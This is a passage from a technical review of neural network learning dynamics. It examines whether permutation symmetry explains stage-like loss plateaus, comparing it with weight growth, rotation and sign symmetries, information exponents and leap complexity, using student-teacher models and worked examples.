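This is again the exponent (α₁ − 1)/α₂, because the strength of unit p is p^(−2β) and its learning rate falls as p^(−β). The waiting times have a different cause and grow with a power of the input dimension, but the sum is the same.

This result also connects the smooth curve to effective width. Student units that have not yet found a teacher unit stay close to zero, so each step adds one effective unit. A student with m units can learn only about m teacher units, and its loss then levels off at roughly m^(1−2β), a power law in the student's width. The proof requires the number of teacher units to be small compared with the input dimension.

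#### Wide networks with equally strong units

Having many units is not enough to produce a power-law loss curve. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* studies a student and teacher of the same width k, which grows with the input dimension d. The outgoing weights are fixed, the teacher's weight vectors are random, and all teacher units matter equally. In simulations with hundreds of units, the loss fell in two or three distinct stages, as it would in a much smaller network.

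The early part of this theory resembles the closed equation for M. Normally, the theory would have to track the overlap of every student unit with every teacher unit, and the number of overlaps grows as k². But before the units specialize, the overlaps are distributed approximately like Gaussian random numbers, so two averages are enough. The first measures how well the sum of the student's weight vectors matches the teacher's sum, which determines the linear part of the target. The second measures the corresponding match for the quadratic part. The student learns the linear part in a number of steps proportional to d and the quadratic part in a number proportional to d². Equations for the two averages closely matched the simulated loss up to the last plateau. For an activation with only linear and quadratic parts, they described training to the end.

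The two theories simplify training in different ways. *Neural Quadratic Forms* drops the higher-order terms because the weights are tiny. The Gaussian description begins with weights of ordinary size. The higher-order terms are present from the start, but they act like noise until the units specialize. Both descriptions fail when these terms begin to matter.

The gap between the stages widens as the network grows. By the specialization times given earlier, a network ten times larger needs ten times as many steps to learn the linear part, 100 times as many to learn the quadratic part and, for ReLU at a fixed learning rate, 1,000 times as many to specialize. Learning the linear and quadratic parts helps shorten the last plateau. It keeps the student's weights near values that match the teacher's overall statistics, which suppresses the random drift that would otherwise mask the weak signal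 towards individual teacher units. For ReLU, the paper estimates that this allows a learning rate about 75 times higher.

The activation function determines how specialization ends. With tanh, each student unit eventually aligns with its own teacher unit. With ReLU, the signal that drives specialization is equally strong for a student unit that points exactly opposite to a teacher unit, so some units settle there and the student never reaches zero loss.

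No comparably simple equations are known for specialization. A description with five averages reproduces training if every student unit starts with some alignment to its own teacher unit, but it does not reproduce the transition from a random start.

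## Is permutation symmetry the cause?

The explanation of stage-like learning requires uneven growth and a suitable starting point as well as interchangeable units. In their 2025 paper on parameter symmetry, however, Ziyin and colleagues treated symmetry as the main factor, hypothesizing that jumps between symmetry groups dominate training.

### Jumps between symmetry groups

Many transformations of a network's weights, such as relabelling its units, leave its output unchanged. The symmetry group of a weight setting consists of those transformations that also leave the weights unchanged. If ten units are identical, the group includes all 10! relabellings, and 9! remain if one unit moves away from the others. According to the hypothesis, a sudden change in the loss accompanies a change in this group. The group shrinks when symmetry breaks, and regularization can later enlarge it.

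Under gradient flow these jumps can only be approximate. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) classified weight settings by the relabellings that leave them unchanged, and proved that for smooth activations gradient flow never crosses from one class to another. Every relabelling changes randomly chosen starting weights, so the group of relabellings that leave the weights exactly unchanged is trivial throughout training. "Breaking" therefore means that the weights move away from the neighbourhood of a symmetric state, and saying when that happens requires a threshold.

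Ziyin and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a five-layer tanh network with 64 units per layer, trained to match a teacher network of the same shape. The student's weights started near zero, and it trained on 300 examples for 50,000 steps. They sorted the units of its first layer by the length of their weight vectors and tracked the 63 distances between neighbours in this order, which averaged about 10⁻⁴ at the start. They counted a symmetry as broken when a distance passed a threshold, which they set between 0.05 and 0.2. The crossings coincided with the rapid falls in the loss, and none occurred on the plateaus. They concluded that changes of symmetry are "potentially" the cause of the steps.

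The timing could also be a by-product of weight growth. Two units can be 0.1 apart only if at least one of them has a weight vector of length 0.05 or more, so in this experiment that unit must first grow several hundredfold. Weight growth also lowers the loss, because a network with tiny weights outputs values close to zero.

The same measurement would succeed even in a network without interchangeable units. In a diagonal linear network, for example, the loss typically drops when one unit grows and moves away from the others, which are still near zero.

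Changing the symmetry is a better test of whether it is the cause than only observing it. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST, starting with some hidden units identical. Under SGD and Adam, the network stayed trapped, and the loss it reached depended on how many units started identical. When they removed the symmetries, the starting state no longer affected the solution.

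Their method replaces ordinary weight decay with a pull towards a fixed random value that differs from weight to weight, so two identical units are pulled differently and separate. The experiment shows that symmetry traps a network that starts in an exactly symmetric state. It gives little evidence about plateaus after a small random start, where the units already differ. Repeating it from such a start would not show whether symmetry causes those plateaus, because the random pulls also move the weights away from zero, which would shorten the plateau even in a network with only one unit.

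Other interventions address different questions. Ziyin and colleagues (2025) removed the symmetries of an 18-layer convolutional network and found that its representations of images from the same class no longer became nearly identical by the end of training. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lim and colleagues removed permutation and scaling symmetries and found that the loss then fell more steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones. But training does not follow that line, so the result describes the shape of the loss function and does not show whether the plateaus would disappear.

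### Silent, proportional and dependent units

A narrow network's solution can be embedded in a wider network in four ways. Only one of them, splitting a unit into copies, relies solely on units being interchangeable. The saddles that Zhang and colleagues observed during training were of the other three kinds.

This weakens the case that permutation symmetry is the cause, most clearly for silent units. A silent unit adds nothing to the sum, and its gradient is zero because φ vanishes at its weights. Both hold whether or not the other units are of the same type. Proportional and dependent units do need a common φ, but they also need φ to scale with u or be linear in it.

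Other networks do visit states with identical units. The student units in Saad and Solla's model are identical on the plateau at small learning rates, and the sigmoid network of Zhang and colleagues stays close to such a state after its first drop. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) covers a model that stores patterns in its hidden units and retrieves the one that best matches an input. Duplicating hidden units turns the solutions of a narrow version of this model into saddles of a wider one. The paper also cites earlier work in which such a model quickly broke permutation symmetry many times in succession during training.

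The remaining cases also count as symmetric if we allow symmetries other than relabelling. Zhao and colleagues consider sign flips. Changing the signs of both u and v leaves the contribution v tanh(u·x) unchanged, and the weights themselves stay the same only when u and v are both zero, which makes the unit silent. If an activation is zero at zero but is not an odd function like tanh, the flip preserves the output only to first order near the silent state, but this is enough to keep a silent unit silent.

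They then prove that, for generic networks with one hidden layer, every invariant manifold that exists for all data and all loss functions comes from a symmetry. The theorem covers networks with one output, no biases and a smooth activation that is not a polynomial. For example, the only such manifolds for the two-unit network a₁exp(w₁x) + a₂exp(w₂x) are the set of states with identical units, its complement and the whole space. The exponential function has no sign symmetry and is not zero at zero, so relabelling the units is the only source of symmetry.

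This partly answers whether the list of invariant manifolds is complete. But the theorem supports a claim about symmetry in general, and permutations are only one source of symmetry. It also does not cover the linear and ReLU networks in which dependent and proportional units appear.

### Rotations of the units

Rotations that mix the units of a linear network also leave its output unchanged. A rotation of two units by an angle α gives

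θ₁′ = θ₁ cos α − θ₂ sin α

θ₂′ = θ₁ sin α + θ₂ cos α.

The learning equations keep the same form when the hidden units are replaced by any mixtures of them, and the same is true of the networks of Bocchi and colleagues. The individual units therefore have no special role in these models.

If we also allow mirror reflections, the larger symmetry accounts for all the special states of a linear network. For every number c, there is a reflection that leaves the weights unchanged exactly when θ₂ = cθ₁. With c = 1, it exchanges the two units. With c = 0, it flips the sign of unit 2, which changes nothing if that unit's weights are all zero. With c = ½, it replaces θ₁ by 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ and θ₂ by 0.8θ₁ − 0.6θ₂, which changes nothing if each weight of unit 2 is half the corresponding weight of unit 1. Exchanging units is thus one case in a continuous family, and c = 1 has no special importance in a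 linear network started from random weights.

In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin and colleagues give the best reply by deriving rotation symmetry from permutation symmetry. When the weights are near zero, the output depends on them only through the matrix M = WWᵀ, which stays the same under any rotation of the units. Because its units are interchangeable, even a tanh network therefore has an approximate rotation symmetry while its weights are small. As the weights grow, higher-order terms become important, and only the symmetries of relabelling units and flipping their signs remain.

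Units of the form v(u·x)² have no such rotation symmetry. Each unit's contribution is cubic in its weights, so mixing two units generally changes the output. The objection therefore applies to linear networks, and to other networks while their leading terms are quadratic in the weights, but not to the networks in which single units outgrow the rest.

### A single unit and its sign

The one-unit network f(x) = vux has no units to exchange, yet its loss starts on a plateau. Its symmetry is a sign flip, which turns (u, v) into (−u, −v). The origin is the only point the flip leaves unchanged, and the gradient there must be zero because the flip reverses it.

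In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) studied this symmetry in linear networks with weight decay. They reduced the loss to a function of one number, b, which measures the size of the weights. The loss is the same for b and −b, but a trained network must have a nonzero b, so learning has to break the symmetry. They started training with b at exactly zero and added random noise to gradient descent. Linear regression, which has no hidden layer, began learning at once. Networks with one or more hidden layers first went through a long plateau, during which b grew only as the square root of time, as in a random walk.

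With two or more hidden layers, the loss rose slightly before it fell. Weight decay makes zero a local minimum in these networks, so the noise had to carry the weights over a barrier. This kind of plateau does not involve a saddle at the starting point. The paper's theorems describe how the best solution changes with the strength of weight decay, while the evidence for the link to training time comes from the simulations.

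A defender of permutation symmetry can answer that one unit with two weights explains only the first plateau. Several plateaus in a row require several parts that can wait near zero while others learn. But these parts need not be interchangeable. Suppose that the target is 2x₁ + x₂, with two independent inputs of variance one, and compare two linear networks:

| Network | Can units be exchanged? | Drops in the loss | Time of half-height |
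|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit reads both inputs | yes | one, from 2.5 to 0 | 3.3 |
| Unit 1 reads only x₁, unit 2 only x₂ | no | two, from 2.5 to 0.5 to 0 | 3.6 and 6.9 |

The times assume that each direction starts at a strength of one millionth. The fully connected network learns the combination 2x₁ + x₂ as a single direction because it has only one output. Deleting connections makes the units impossible to exchange and creates the second plateau. Each unit still has its own sign-flip symmetry, and each drop breaks one. Permutation symmetry is therefore not necessary for learning in stages, but this example is consistent with a broader hypothesis that includes sign symmetry.

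Interchangeability does affect which unit learns what. In the second network, unit 1 can learn only the coefficient of x₁. In a layer of interchangeable units, any unit can take any role, and the random starting weights determine which role each unit takes.

### A symmetry that is always present

Permutation symmetry is a property of the architecture, so a network has it whatever its initial weights. It therefore cannot explain why the same network learns in steps when it starts from tiny weights but its loss falls smoothly when it starts from large random weights.

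Ziyin and colleagues concede much of this in their 2025 paper. They write that most of their examples combine symmetry with another effect, such as noise or weight decay, and that some of the phenomena may also occur without symmetry. They mention topology as a possible deeper principle. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, they separate the roles of these factors more precisely. Whether a mode leaves zero depends on the sign of its growth rate after subtracting the strength of any weight decay. The starting scale determines how sharp the steps are, and permutation symmetry determines the form of the equations in which these quantities appear.

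This makes the symmetry a background condition, while the two conditions of Zhang and colleagues determine whether training moves from saddle to saddle.

The hypothesis does not always hold, even as a claim about where plateaus occur. In the networks of Bocchi and colleagues, the weight vectors on the plateau are perpendicular to each other and equally long. No relabelling, sign flip or rotation of the units leaves these vectors unchanged, so the network is on a long plateau without being near a state that has any of these symmetries.

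### How much symmetry survives each step

The two main mechanisms use symmetry differently, as a count of the remaining symmetries shows. The table counts the relabellings of units that leave the weights of a ten-unit layer unchanged, treating weights still near their tiny starting values as exactly zero. For linear units, it also gives the number of independent angles needed to describe the rotations that leave the weights unchanged.

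| Stage | Units v(u·x)²: relabellings | Linear units: relabellings | Linear units: rotation angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plateau | 10! = 3,628,800 | 10! = 3,628,800 | 45 |
| After one step | 9! = 362,880 | 1 | 36 |
| After two steps | 8! = 40,320 | 1 | 28 |

With units of the form v(u·x)², one unit becomes large at each step, and the silent units remain interchangeable. The symmetry group therefore shrinks one unit at a time, as the 2025 hypothesis predicts.

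In a linear network, all ten units grow along the first direction together, but to different sizes because their random starting weights differed. After the first step, any relabelling that moves a unit therefore changes the weights, so the second step has no permutation symmetry left to break. The weight vectors are still linearly dependent, since all ten lie along one line after the first step and in a plane after the second. The symmetry that corresponds to this dependence is rotation of the units, and the group of rotations that leave the weights unchanged shrinks at every step.

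Saad and Solla's model gives a third pattern. When the teacher units are equally important, all K! relabellings survive until the end of the plateau and then disappear during the same escape.

In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) warn against taking the analogy with physics too literally. They call the specialization of hidden units "reminiscent of symmetry breaking" but stress that the network keeps its exact permutation invariance. The probability distribution of the trained weights over many random starts may also remain unchanged when units are swapped. In one run, unit 3 might learn the first teacher unit, but over many runs every unit is equally likely to do so. Huang and Deng conclude that the model determines which quantity best describes the change and whether there is a sharp transition at all.

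### Plateaus that the target creates

Some plateaus depend mainly on how the target relates to the inputs. Consider one unit, f(x) = σ(u·x), with d independent Gaussian inputs and a weight vector u that always has length one. If the target depends only on x₁, the unit must turn u towards the x₁ axis to learn it. At a random start, the overlap m between u and that axis is about 1/√d.

The speed of turning depends on the target's information exponent, a measure that Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced in 2021. It is the lowest degree k, not counting the constant term, in the target's expansion in Hermite polynomials. The target x₁ has exponent 1, x₁² − 1 has exponent 2, and x₁³ − 3x₁ has exponent 3. If the activation also contains a term of degree k with a suitable sign, a small positive overlap grows approximately as

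dm/dt = m^(k−1).

For 10,000 inputs, m starts at about 0.01. With the rate constant set to one, the time to reach an overlap of order one is:

| Information exponent k | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 5,000 |

For k of two or more, a chain of k small weights that all start at 0.01 has the same escape times, because it follows the same equation. But here the weights have ordinary size throughout, and there is only one unit. For k = 3, the loss differs between m and −m, so symmetry under flipping the sign of the overlap cannot explain the plateau.

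Leap complexity extends the idea to targets that depend on several inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced it in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023). When the inputs are +1 or −1, the target can be written as a sum of products of inputs. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product introduces when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible.

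The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each product adds one new input to those already known. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 3 because, after learning x₁, the network must find three more inputs together, and none of them gives a useful signal alone.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training time grows as d raised to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, this gives about 10,000 steps for the first target and a million for the second. They proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer, under additional assumptions about how training proceeds, and showed that the network learns the relevant inputs in a saddle-to-saddle sequence. The same network, with the same interchangeable units, can be trained on either target, so permutation symmetry cannot explain the hundredfold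 difference.

Both causes can operate in the same network. In Ren and colleagues' model, the high-order activation sets the waiting times, and each teacher unit the student finds adds an effective unit.

Changing the starting weights can help tell the causes apart. Dividing both weights of f(x) = vux by ten adds 2.3 units of time to its plateau. In the one-unit model with a weight vector of length one, only the starting direction matters, and raising the input dimension from 10,000 to a million lengthens the plateau for the target x₁³ − 3x₁ about tenfold.
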